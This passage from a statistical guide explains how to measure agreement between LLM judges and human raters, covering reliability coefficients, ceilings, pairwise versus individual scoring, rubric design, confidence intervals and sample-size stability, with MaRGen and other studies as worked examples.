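Some researchers respond by defining chance agreement differently. Randolph's kappa treats every label as equally likely, and is 0.77 for the same 26 comparisons. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of a legal search tool at Bloomberg, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) prefer Gwet's AC2, a coefficient that is less affected by lopsided scores. They found an AC2 of 0.78 and an alpha of 0.70 with GPT-4o as judge, and an AC2 of 0.47 and an alpha of 0.32 with the older Llama 2.

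Whether the higher or lower coefficient is the better guide depends on the question. An alpha near zero is misleading if the question is whether one chatbot usually beats another, because near-unanimous verdicts are good evidence of that. A low value is a fair warning if the question is whether raters can tell better items from worse ones, because a sample in which almost every item gets the same score hardly tests that. Raters such as the SummEval experts, who mostly gave 5s for fluency, can agree very often yet provide little ranking for a judge to reproduce. Reporting how often raters used each score alongside the coefficient lets readers see which situation applies.

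### From one rater to the mean of several

Suppose each rating is the sum of a true score, meaning the average that a very large group of similar raters would give, and an independent error. Let *r* be the reliability of a single rater, so that a fraction *r* of the variance belongs to the true scores and 1 - *r* to error. Averaging *k* ratings leaves the true part alone and divides the error variance by *k*. The reliability of the mean is therefore

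$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

This is the *Spearman-Brown formula*. For *r*, one can use the single-rater consistency ICC or, with two raters, the correlation between their scores. These two measures are equal if both raters' scores have the same spread, and otherwise the ICC is a little lower.

MaRGen's 0.53 is roughly 0.5. When two reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.5, their mean has a reliability of 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. So about a third of the variation in the average human ratings is noise that another pair of reviewers would not reproduce.

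Turned around, the formula gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability *R*:

$$k = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

When *r* = 0.5, averaging four raters gives a reliability of 0.8, and averaging nine gives 0.9. Shrout and Fleiss advise using the lower end of the confidence interval for *r* in this calculation, to be safe. That advice is hard to follow after a pilot with two raters and 20 reports, because a correlation of 0.5 from 20 items has a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.77. With *r* = 0.07, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 50 raters.

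### The ceiling

Now imagine a judge that produces the true scores exactly. Its correlation with the panel's average $\bar{x}$ would still be below 1, because the average contains noise that no judge can predict. The noise is unrelated to the true scores *T*, so the covariance of *T* and $\bar{x}$ is just the variance of *T*, and

$$\text{corr}(T, \bar{x}) = \frac{\text{var}(T)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(T)\,\text{var}(\bar{x})}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{var}(T)}{\text{var}(\bar{x})}} = \sqrt{R_k}$$

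This square root is the *ceiling*, which is 0.82 for a mean with a reliability of 0.67. A perfect judge's correlation with the mean human rating could exceed the ceiling by chance in a small sample, but not on average.

An imperfect judge's correlation falls by the same proportion, provided its errors are unrelated to the panel's. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling therefore estimates the judge's correlation with the average rating of a very large panel of the same kind. With a ceiling of 0.82, an observed correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.6 / 0.82, or about 0.73.

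The corrected value is easy to misuse. It describes agreement with more people like these reviewers, so any taste they share counts as correct. SummEval's two panels showed that a reliable average may not measure what another group of readers values. The correction should also remove only the noise in the panel's ratings. A textbook version removes the noise in the judge's scores too, but if those scores change from run to run, that variation still affects the people who use them.

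The bigger problem with 20 items is that the ceiling is so uncertain. If the true correlation between the reviewers could be anything from 0.07 to 0.77, the ceiling could be anything from 0.37 to 0.93. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.6 by 0.93 gives 0.64, and dividing it by 0.37 gives 1.6, which is impossible for a correlation. The correction cannot make up for a small sample, and the uncorrected figure should always appear beside the corrected one.

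### Comparing the judge with a person fairly

Papers often set the judge's correlation with the average rating beside the correlation between two people, as with MaRGen's 0.60 and 0.53, although the average is the steadier target. A person compared with the same average would also do better, and it is possible to work out by how much. If all raters are equally reliable and correlate at *r* with one another, a further rater's expected correlation with the mean of *k* others is

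$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}}$$

When each pair of reviewers' scores correlates at *r* = 0.5, a third reviewer's scores would correlate at about 0.58 with the mean of the first two. The table shows how the benchmarks rise as the panel grows, even though the individual reviewers are no better.

| Raters in the panel | Reliability of their mean | Ceiling | One more person against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
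| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The same formulas can be applied to MaRGen's exact figures for pairwise scoring:

| Human rating | Reviewers with each other | Expected for a third reviewer against their mean | Judge against their mean | Ceiling | Judge, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
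| Mean of the five dimensions | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The judge did about as well as an additional reviewer would have on overall quality, but much worse on the mean of the five dimensions, where the reviewers agreed with each other much more. The headline result uses the overall ratings, which were noisier and made the judge look better. With 20 reports, neither result is precise enough to be conclusive.

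*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison in a study of chatbot advice in Spanish. Three annotators rated each of 198 answers. The rank correlation between an LLM judge's scores and the annotators' average ratings was 0.56 for how technical the language was and 0.42 for helpfulness, while pairs of annotators reached only about 0.31 and 0.15. The paper attributes the difference to averaging, which explains less than half of it. By the formula above, a fourth annotator's ratings would be expected to correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.42 and 0.22. Some of the remaining gap may come from selection, because the paper reports, for each quality, whichever judge model best matched these same annotations.

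A *leave-one-out* comparison does away with the assumption that all raters are equally good. It goes like this:

1. Set one rater aside and average the scores of the others.
2. Correlate the absent rater's scores with that average.
3. Correlate the judge's scores with the same average.
4. Repeat for every rater, then compare the mean of the human correlations with the mean of the judge's.

The judge and each human rater are now compared with the same target. With only two raters, the "average of the others" is a single person, so the comparison is between the judge's typical correlation with one reviewer and the reviewers' correlation with each other. Koshkin and colleagues don't report the judge's correlation with a single reviewer. If their two reviewers' scores are equally spread out, the published figures imply that it is 0.60 × √(1.53 / 2), or 0.52, compared with 0.53 between the reviewers.

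A judge can beat the leave-one-out figure for people without being superhuman, because one person's scores are noisy and a judge that steadily tracks the shared opinion may well be closer to the average than a typical reader. The human figure and the ceiling are best reported together, as Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) do in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*. They had about 17 people rate how strongly each of 316 phrases suggests a woman, a man or a non-binary person, and compared 16 language models with the averages. For two of the three categories, the models tended to agree with the averages as well as the typical rater did, or better.

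### Uneven panels and the rho-Perfect estimate

The formulas so far assume the same number of ratings for every item. Larger collections seldom have that, and raters may argue over some items far more than others. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates the ceiling directly from the spread of ratings within each item:

$$\rho\text{-Perfect} = \sqrt{\frac{V - N}{V}} \qquad N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{s_i^2}{m_i}$$

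*V* is the variance of the items' average ratings. For item *i*, $s_i^2$ is the variance of its individual ratings and $m_i$ is the number of ratings, so $s_i^2/m_i$ is the noise variance of its average. *N* is the mean of $s_i^2/m_i$ across items, and *V* − *N* estimates the variance that a perfect predictor could explain.

The square of this estimate should equal the correlation between two separate panels rating the same items, so it can be tested. Cumlin split the raters of four collections into random halves and used one half to predict its correlation with the other. Three predictions matched the actual correlations to two decimal places (0.80, 0.73 and 0.50), and the fourth was 0.26 when the actual correlation was 0.30. For a set of film ratings, in which some films had five ratings and others hundreds, an absolute-agreement ICC gave 0.90, far above the actual correlation of 0.73.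 The collections covered speech, films and music, so nobody has yet shown how well the estimate works on ratings of writing.

Cumlin also reports that a program's predictions of the quality of speech recordings correlated at 0.87 with average human ratings over a whole test set, but at only 0.39 on recordings with bursts of distortion. The ceiling fell too, from 0.95 to 0.70, so noisier ratings explain part of the drop. The program still had plenty of room to improve.

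When every rater scores every item, rho-Perfect comes out too low. The spread within an item includes differences in the raters' leniency, but these don't lower the correlation. On Shrout and Fleiss's ratings, rho-Perfect gives a ceiling of 0.67, whereas the consistency ICC gives 0.95. Subtracting each rater's mean from their scores before the calculation removes nearly all of this gap.

Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. MaRGen has only 20 items with two ratings each, and its published tables leave out the individual scores that the formula needs. Pieper and Voran (2026) derived the same ceiling independently in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*. When a paper reports only averages, they suggest using a typical rating variance from similar studies. Across 18 tests of speech, images and video on a 1 to 5 scale, the variance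 within an item averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.42 to 0.93. Ratings of long reports could easily vary more, so a borrowed value is a stopgap.

### Items on which people agree

A single coefficient for the whole dataset mixes items the raters agree on with items they disagree on. Elangovan and colleagues separated the two. Their clearest results come from MNLI, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs. Five people judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet judged each pair 20 times, and the team compared its most common answer with the people's most common answer.

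| Items | Share of items | Alpha among the people | Alpha between judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge looks better than the human raters on items where they disagree and worse where they are unanimous, although it seems to match them over the whole set. Elangovan and colleagues show with a simulation that even random labels can seem to perform reasonably well on contested items. If two people have given different answers, a third answer chosen at random can only match one of them or differ from both, so it cannot do much worse than they did.

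However, the human scores of 1.00 and 0.04 reflect how the team selected the items. It chose the first set because the raters were unanimous and the second because they disagreed. A sixth person would not have scored 1.00 on the unanimous items either. The comparison on contested items is again unfair, because it measures the judge against the majority and the people against one another. The judge's results on the unanimous items are more informative. Its answer differed from the one all five people gave on 11% of those items, and noise in the human answers is a poor explanation for those errors.

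For written quality, how much better a model matches the experts when they agree with each other depends on the measure. Elangovan and colleagues tested three model judges on SummEval and split the summaries by how far the three experts agreed. On relevance, the alpha between GPT-4's rating and the experts' median was only 0.30 where the experts were unanimous, compared with 0.25 overall. The rank correlation was 0.69 on the unanimous summaries and 0.40 on the most contested ones. So GPT-4 ordered the clear cases fairly well but often gave different scores from the experts. Another judge, Mistral Large 2, never gave a 1 for coherence and hardly ever a 5, while the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. Some of the higher correlation on unanimous summaries reflects their wider spread in quality, because people tend to agree most about very good and very bad texts, which are the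 easiest to put in order.

These judges all date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may make fewer errors on the clear cases. Whichever model is used, a study with a few hundred items can report the judge's results separately for the third with the most rater agreement and the third with the least. Twenty reports are too few for separate correlations, but a team can still list the reports that both reviewers scored alike and read the ones that the judge scored differently.

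## Getting scores from the judge and comparing them with the human average

On MaRGen's 20 reports, the same model's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.60 when it compared reports in pairs and at 0.30 when it scored them one at a time. How a researcher asks for scores can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. The choice of statistic also matters, because the same scores can look excellent by one measure and poor by another. Both the scoring method and the statistic are best chosen before anyone sees the results.

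### Scoring reports one at a time or in pairs

Individual scoring needs only one request per report, and a report's score doesn't depend on which other reports are in the set. Its main weakness is that scores bunch together, as MaRGen's did between 6.5 and 8.25. A longer scale doesn't necessarily help. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two answers to the same prompt got identical scores about two-thirds of the time.

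There is a fairly cheap way to get finer scores. Before a model writes its score, it assigns a probability to each possible number, and Haldar and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate an expected score. If a model gives a 4 a probability of 0.6 and a 5 a probability of 0.4, the expected score is 4.4. A summary with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 4.1, although the model would most likely write "4" for both. (Haldar and colleagues then rounded to whole numbers, which throws the extra detail away again.)

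Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, but averaging repeated answers gives nearly the same result. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each model the same questionnaire 30 times. For the seven models that provided probabilities, the average answers correlated at 0.999 with the expected answers calculated from those probabilities. Averaging only works if the answers vary. Contreras set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 1.0. MaRGen's judge ran at 0.1, where repeated answers will mostly be the same.

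Pairwise scoring avoids bunching by making the judge choose between two answers. Landesberg compared the two methods on 7,000 pairs of answers, using the same GPT-5 judge, and checked its choices against the dataset's reference scores.

| | Individual scoring | Pairwise scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the judge left tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct choices when it did not tie | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of the possible improvement captured | 21.1% | 61.2% |

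In the last row, 0% means the judge did no better than picking at random, and 100% means it always picked the better answer. Most of the gain from pairwise scoring came from breaking ties. In 3,662 pairs, the individual scores were tied although the reference scores differed, and the pairwise judge chose correctly in 78.5% of them. The 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which makes both methods look better. In a stricter test, judges had to find the best of four answers by comparing every pair, and Landesberg accounted for how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) each method used. Pairwise scoring did worse than individual scoring in this test with GPT-4.1-mini, and also in a small trial with GPT-5.

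A set of *n* reports contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons for 20 reports and 124,750 for 500. Judges tend to favour whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second, so each pair should run in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons. If the winner changes with the order, the pair usually counts as a draw. Repeating a comparison in the same order reduces random variation but not this bias.

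Individual scoring also has order effects. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that when a prompt lists the possible scores with a description of each, models are more likely to give scores at particular positions in the list. When one prompt asks about several criteria, the order of the criteria also shifts the scores. Averaging over a few random orders reduced the error for most of the models they tested.

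A more serious objection to pairwise scoring is that it can strengthen a judge's other biases. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that judges' preference for long answers and an authoritative tone grew when they saw two answers side by side. Their remedy was to have the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing them. MaRGen's judge wrote a review of both reports before naming a winner, but it could see both while writing. If the panel also liked longer reports, such a bias could even be part of the reason for a higher correlation from pairwise scoring.

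The wins then have to become scores. MaRGen's method, averaging wins and losses, is fine when every report meets every other report. If each report meets only some of the others, one with weak opponents will score too high. The *Bradley-Terry model* corrects for this by giving each report a strength $\theta$ and finding the strengths that best explain the results:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

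A report whose strength is one unit higher than its opponent's should win about 73% of the time. Both methods score a report relative to the others in its set. Adding ten excellent reports would therefore lower the scores of the original 20, and a set of bad reports would have the same average score as a set of good ones. Someone who needs to know whether this month's reports are better than last month's must either use individual scores or include some of last month's reports in the comparisons.

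### One overall question or a detailed rubric

A judge's prompt can contain a single question about overall quality or a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The evidence on whether a detailed rubric helps is mixed.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long research reports, so it is one of the closest studies to MaRGen's situation. Two experts in the relevant field rated each of 45 reports. Five models then judged the same reports under four sets of instructions, each adding to the one before. The last set added expert guidance, a list of points that a good report on that topic should contain, which one specialist wrote and another checked.

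| What the judge received | *r* with experts, mean of five judges (standard deviation) | Share of pairs ordered like the experts | Agreement among the judges (single-rater ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about overall quality | 0.63 (0.16) | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| + broad quality dimensions | 0.66 (0.11) | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| + a rubric of 101 items | 0.64 (0.12) | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| + expert guidance for the topic | 0.73 (0.06) | 0.84 | 0.56 |
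| *Experts with each other* | *0.81* | *0.79* | |

The detailed rubric lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64. With 45 reports, the difference is too small to show that the rubric did harm, but the 101 extra items evidently didn't help. The expert guidance helped, and it also increased agreement among the five judges. It described what a correct and complete report on the topic would say, which a general rubric cannot do, but a specialist has to write new guidance for every topic.

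*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using a model to grade open-ended work, including student essays and long answers about biology. The simplest method, which put the whole rubric in one prompt and asked for one score, did best. Its scores were on average 9 to 25 percentage points closer to the experts' grades than those of baseline model graders. Grading each criterion in the rubric separately did consistently worse than the simpler approaches. Two methods that automatically rewrote the rubric or the prompt also did badly, often because they adapted too closely to artificial practice data. A checklist sometimes helped smaller models.

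*LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, a study of drilling reports, seems to point the other way. Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues had models compare a generated sentence about an oil well with a reference sentence. The judges used a minimal prompt, eight weighted criteria, or the same criteria with the total calculated outside the model. Models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed better with experts when they had the detailed criteria. Smaller models misapplied the criteria, and the weights carried those mistakes into the total. Benzine and colleagues recommend leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software.

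These results conflict less than they seem to. RAND's winning method used a full rubric, so it is evidence against splitting a rubric up, but not against having one. The drilling criteria contained expert knowledge, such as which mismatch matters most (the main operation counted for half the score), and in that respect they resemble DEER's guidance more than its general rubric. Matching a sentence to a reference is also a much narrower task than judging a six-page report. The studies also used different statistics. RAND measured the distance between scores, so a method that ranked essays well but graded them all too harshly would do poorly on that measure but well on DEER's correlations.

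For a check like MaRGen's, researchers can sensibly start with one prompt that contains the panel's own instructions and asks for an overall score. If a specialist is available, a short list of what a good report on this brief should cover is a sensible next addition. Researchers can try other versions on a few pilot reports, but they should leave those reports out of the final comparison, because the winning prompt may have done best on them partly by luck.

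### Why a consistent judge can still disagree with people

People sometimes defend a judge by showing that it gives the same score every time. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two small models that run on a local computer. Each model scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100 three times, and nine people rated the same answers.

| | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) |
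|---|---|---|
| Identical score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| *r* with the average human rating | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Mean distance from the average human rating | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Mean score minus mean human rating | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

Llama 3 was the more consistent of the two judges but agreed less with people. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because the average correlation between the nine raters' scores was 0.97, which is unusually high. On the 60 answers to writing tasks, the two judges' correlations with people were only 0.16 and 0.13.

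Repeating a request changes only the random part of the model's output, so a model that overrates confident prose will do so in every run. Consistency is worth checking, because a judge whose scores vary a lot from run to run can't agree closely with anyone, but it is little evidence of agreement with people. Agreement between two judges doesn't establish that either. The two models' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, higher than either model's correlation with the human average, perhaps because they make some of the same mistakes. Both models date from 2024 and the answers came from a very weak model, so current judges may well get higher correlations, but their agreement with people would still have to be measured separately.

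### What each statistic ignores

Suppose people give four reports average ratings of 4, 5, 6 and 7. Judge A gives the same reports 7, 8, 9 and 10, and Judge B gives them 6, 5, 6 and 5.

| Statistic | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 1.00 | -0.45 |
| Spearman's correlation | 1.00 | -0.45 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | -0.41 |
| Pairs ordered as people ordered them | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 (2 tied) |
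| Absolute-agreement ICC, single rater | 0.27 | -0.50 |
| Mean absolute error | 3 | 1 |
| Signed bias | +3 | 0 |

Judge A orders the reports perfectly but scores each one three points too high. To get its intraclass correlation, treat the judge and the human average as two raters. The analysis of variance from the previous section gives an item variance of 1.67, a rater variance of 4.5 and nothing left over, so

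$$ICC_{agreement} = \frac{1.67}{1.67 + 4.5} = 0.27$$

The correlation of 1 and the coefficient of 0.27 are both correct. Judge A is perfect for finding the best report, but nearly useless to a client who only accepts reports that score 7 or more, because it would pass all four reports when people would pass only one.

*Pearson's correlation* ignores level and spread, and it is also sensitive to extreme items. Suppose people rate five reports 1, 6, 6, 7 and 7, and a judge gives them 1, 7, 6, 7 and 6. The correlation is 0.96, but without the first report it is exactly 0. Plotting the scores first will usually reveal such a case.

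*Spearman's correlation* is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, so one terrible report counts only as last place. In the same example it is 0.56. It also works for curved relationships, so it suits scores derived from wins, since a win rate can't rise above 100% however good a report is. But it treats a gap of 0.1 between two reports the same as a gap of three points.

*Kendall's tau* is the number of pairs of texts that the judge and the panel rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. When scores are tied, a version called tau-b adjusts the divisor. Tau is usually smaller than Spearman's correlation on the same data, so a tau from one paper shouldn't be compared with a Spearman's correlation from another.

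*The share of pairs ordered the same way* is the easiest measure to explain to a client. Without ties it equals (1 + tau)/2, so guessing gives 50%, and 68% corresponds to a tau of only 0.36. *Deep FinResearch Bench* chose GPT-5 as its judge using the share of report pairs that people and the judge graded alike, on four investment reports for each of eight companies. Pearson's and Spearman's correlations led to the same choice. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), the judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts 68% of the time on ten pairs of research reports, more often than two experts agreed with each other. The comparison is fair because both figures measure agreement with a single person, but with only ten pairs, the 95% interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%. A paper should also state how it counts ties, because if it leaves them out, a judge that ties most pairs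 can still look accurate on the rest.

*Absolute-agreement ICC* penalises errors of order, level and spread together, so a low value doesn't show which kind of error caused it. Krippendorff's alpha has the same limitation, which makes one of Haldar and colleagues' findings harder to interpret. They chose alpha over a correlation because scores from 1 to 5 are ordered categories, whose steps may not be equally large. They trained a simple statistical model to predict the experts' ratings of SummEval's summaries from a few dozen features of a judge's internal activity. For coherence, Gemma 3's reported scores had an alpha of 0.50 with the experts' ratings, and the predictions had an alpha of 0.68. For fluency, the two alphas were -0.42 and 0.56. The predictions beat the reported scores in seven of eight cases, and Haldar and colleagues conclude that a judge's reported score can be a poorer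 guide to quality than its internal activity. However, the trained model had seen 1,280 expert ratings and could learn that experts nearly always give a 5 for fluency, while the judge's reported scores weren't adjusted to match the experts' use of the scale. Some of the improvement probably comes from that adjustment, and a rank correlation would help to show how much.

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the judge's score and the human one, and *signed bias* is the average difference with its sign kept. Neither measures ordering. Judge B ranks the reports almost backwards, yet it has the smaller error and no bias because its scores stay near the middle of the scale. Any judge that does this will have a small error when items are of similar quality, so it helps to report, as a baseline, the error from giving every item the overall human mean. An overall error can also hide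 much larger errors on one type of item. In *CLIMATEAGENT* (2025), a system that writes reports on climate data, the judge's scores were on average 0.33 to 0.55 points from an expert's in five subject areas but 1.92 points away in the sixth, atmospheric rivers.

A constant error like judge A's is easy to correct by subtracting three points, as long as the correction is estimated on one set of reports and tested on another. It is harder to correct a judge that puts reports in the wrong order. Landesberg rescaled five judges' scores to match the reference scores more closely, using a method that never reverses the order of two scores. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the judges became no better at picking the best answer to a prompt.

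Whether a judge appears to match human agreement can depend on which statistic is reported. In DEER, judges given expert guidance ordered 84% of pairs the same way as the experts, while the experts agreed with each other on 79%. But the judges' Pearson and Spearman correlations with the experts were lower than those between the experts.

### Single items and system averages

Averaging a judge's scores for each system cancels out much of the random error, and Contreras's study of 25 language models shows the effect. The study measured the models' behaviour, such as how cautious or wordy they are, rather than the quality of their writing, but the statistical issue is the same. Online raters gave 906 ratings to 300 of the models' responses, and three LLM judges rated the same responses. On single responses, the correlation between people and judges ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for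 guardedness. When Contreras averaged the ratings for each model, these correlations rose to 0.38 and 0.78.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose differences between systems make up 20% of the variation in both the judge's scores and the human ratings, and both agree perfectly on those differences. Everything else in their scores is unrelated. The correlation on single items is then only 0.20. Averaging 12 items per system divides the unrelated part by 12, so the correlation between system averages is

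$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.80/12} = 0.75$$

With 100 items per system it would be 0.96, although averaging would not remove a bias towards one system.

Two details make Contreras's higher figures less impressive. The 300 responses were chosen to span a wide range of judge scores, which tends to raise correlations. The correlation for guardedness also fell from 0.78 to 0.63 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.84) when the judges' averages covered all 2,500 responses and the human averages still covered 300. Comparing 25 systems gives a sample size of 25, regardless of how many texts each system wrote.

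Conversely, the overall correlation can overstate how well a judge chooses between answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but at only 0.27 within prompts, after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its answers' scores. Some prompts led to poor answers from every system, and the judge gave those answers lower scores, which raised the overall correlation but didn't help it choose between them. When it chose one of four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. Adding deliberately bad answers to the test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. Landesberg estimates that achieving half the possible improvement in this setting would require a within-prompt correlation of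 about 0.42.

MaRGen's 20 reports all came from the same prompts, so its 0.60 is a within-prompt correlation. This makes it more relevant to choosing among drafts than a 0.60 from mixed topics. But one system wrote all the reports, so we can't use them to calculate a correlation between system averages.

### Matching the statistic to the use

When a decision depends on the exact score, as with a pass mark, the absolute-agreement ICC and the signed bias matter most. In MaRGen, for example, the Reviewer stops issuing revision requests when a draft scores 10 out of 10. For the three uses of a judge described at the start, the order of the texts or the gap between groups matters more than the exact score.

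| Use of the judge's scores | Main statistic | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking single reports | Spearman's correlation with the average human rating, calculated within each brief if there are several | Share of pairs ordered alike, and how many pairs the judge left tied |
| Comparing systems | With many systems, the correlation between the judge's and the panel's system averages; with two, the gap between the judge's averages set against the gap between the panel's | Signed bias for each system separately |
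| Choosing or improving outputs | For choosing, the share of the possible improvement in human ratings that the judge's picks capture; for revising, the change in human ratings from first draft to last | Correlation among drafts written for the same brief |

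## What a correlation from twenty items can show

Koshkin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 across the twenty reports their reviewers read. Someone who wants to use the judge on other reports needs the *true correlation*, the value that a very large number of similar reports would give. With only twenty reports to estimate it from, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to about 0.8.

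### Calculating the interval

A *95% confidence interval* is the range of true values compatible with the data, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of studies. For a correlation, the interval usually extends further on one side of the measured value than the other, because the spread of measured correlations depends on the true correlation *ρ*, which we don't know. Across samples of *n* items, the measured correlation *r* has a standard deviation of about (1 − *ρ*²)/√*n*, which shrinks as *ρ* approaches 1.

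The statistician Ronald Fisher solved this by converting *r* to another scale, *z*, on which the spread is the same for every *ρ*. A small change in *r* changes *z* by that amount times the slope of the conversion, so a slope of 1/(1 − *r*²) cancels the unwanted term. The function with this slope is

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The standard deviation of *z* is about 1/√*n*, and 1/√(*n* − 3) is more accurate in small samples. For MaRGen's 0.60 and 20 reports, the calculation goes like this:

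1. Convert the correlation: *z* = ½ ln(1.6/0.4) = 0.693.
2. Find the margin: 1.96/√17 = 0.475.
3. Subtract and add it, which gives 0.218 and 1.169.
4. Convert both ends back with *r* = (e^{2z} − 1)/(e^{2z} + 1), which gives 0.21 and 0.82.

It is easier to judge these limits as the chance that the judge puts two randomly chosen reports in the same order as the panel's average. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, that chance is

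$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Guessing gives 50%, and a correlation of 0.6 gives about 70%. The table shows how the range narrows if larger studies also find 0.6.

| Items | 95% interval around *r* = 0.6 | Chance of ordering two reports as the panel would |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 | 57% to 81% |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 | 63% to 77% |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 65% to 75% |
| 250 | 0.51 to 0.67 | 67% to 74% |

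The judge gets barely more than half of the pairs right at the bottom of the first range and four in five at the top.

MaRGen's other correlations are just as uncertain. The correlation of 0.43 between the two scoring methods has an interval of -0.02 to 0.73, and the individual method's 0.30 for overall quality has an interval of -0.16 to 0.66. The pairwise method's 0.04 for clarity is compatible with a true correlation of 0.47, so the study doesn't show that pairwise scores are unrelated to clarity.

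*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives the slightly different margins needed for rank correlations. For Spearman's correlation, the margin in step 2 is multiplied by √(1 + *r*²/2), so a correlation of 0.6 from 20 items has an interval of 0.17 to 0.84. For Kendall's tau, the margin is 1.96 × √0.437/√(*n* − 4). Fisher's *z* also tends to be slightly too high in small samples. A correction described in *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic* would subtract about 0.035 from MaRGen's value, which is small compared with the margin of 0.475.

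### Significance and size

MaRGen's p-value of under 0.01 rejects only a true correlation of zero, which is a very easy test to pass. If readers like longer reports, a program that only counted words would pass it with enough items. The same twenty reports don't reject a true correlation of 0.3 (*p* = 0.11), and a judge with that correlation would order only about 60% of pairs correctly.

Small samples also exaggerate the results that reach significance. The test behind the p-value uses

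$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

With 20 items, a correlation must be at least 0.44 to be statistically significant (*p* < 0.05). If many teams each used 20 reports to test a model whose true correlation with the average human rating was 0.3, about a quarter would get a significant result, and their correlations would average about 0.55, nearly twice the true value. The other teams might change the prompt and try again, or never publish. We can't tell whether this happened in any particular study, but a reader who mostly sees significant correlations from small samples should expect larger studies to find lower ones.

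### When correlations settle

Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, asked how many observations it takes before a correlation stops changing much as more data are added. In their opening example, which uses real data from an online questionnaire, the correlation between two personality scales was 0.69 after 20 people and 0.26 after all 274. Both values were highly significant. The correlation stayed within about 0.1 of its final value only from the 161st person on.

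They then simulated the process for seven true correlations. For each one, they created a population of a million cases and drew 100,000 samples of 1,000 from it. They recalculated each sample's correlation at every size from 20 upwards and recorded the size after which it stayed within a chosen corridor around the true value. The published figures are the sizes by which 80%, 90% or 95% of the samples had settled.

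The original code had a misplaced parenthesis. The paper described corridors measured on Fisher's *z* scale, but the program measured them in *r*. The corrected code, in nicebread's *corEvol*, an online repository, produces both versions. These are the results for a true correlation of 0.6:

| Corridor | Range of *r* | 80% settled | 90% settled | 95% settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 in *r* | 0.50 to 0.70 | 105 | 152 | 203 |
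| ±0.15 in *r* | 0.45 to 0.75 | 46 | 68 | 91 |
| ±0.20 in *r* | 0.40 to 0.80 | 26 | 38 | 52 |
| ±0.10 in *z* | 0.53 to 0.66 | 260 | 371 | 486 |
| ±0.15 in *z* | 0.50 to 0.69 | 116 | 166 | 219 |
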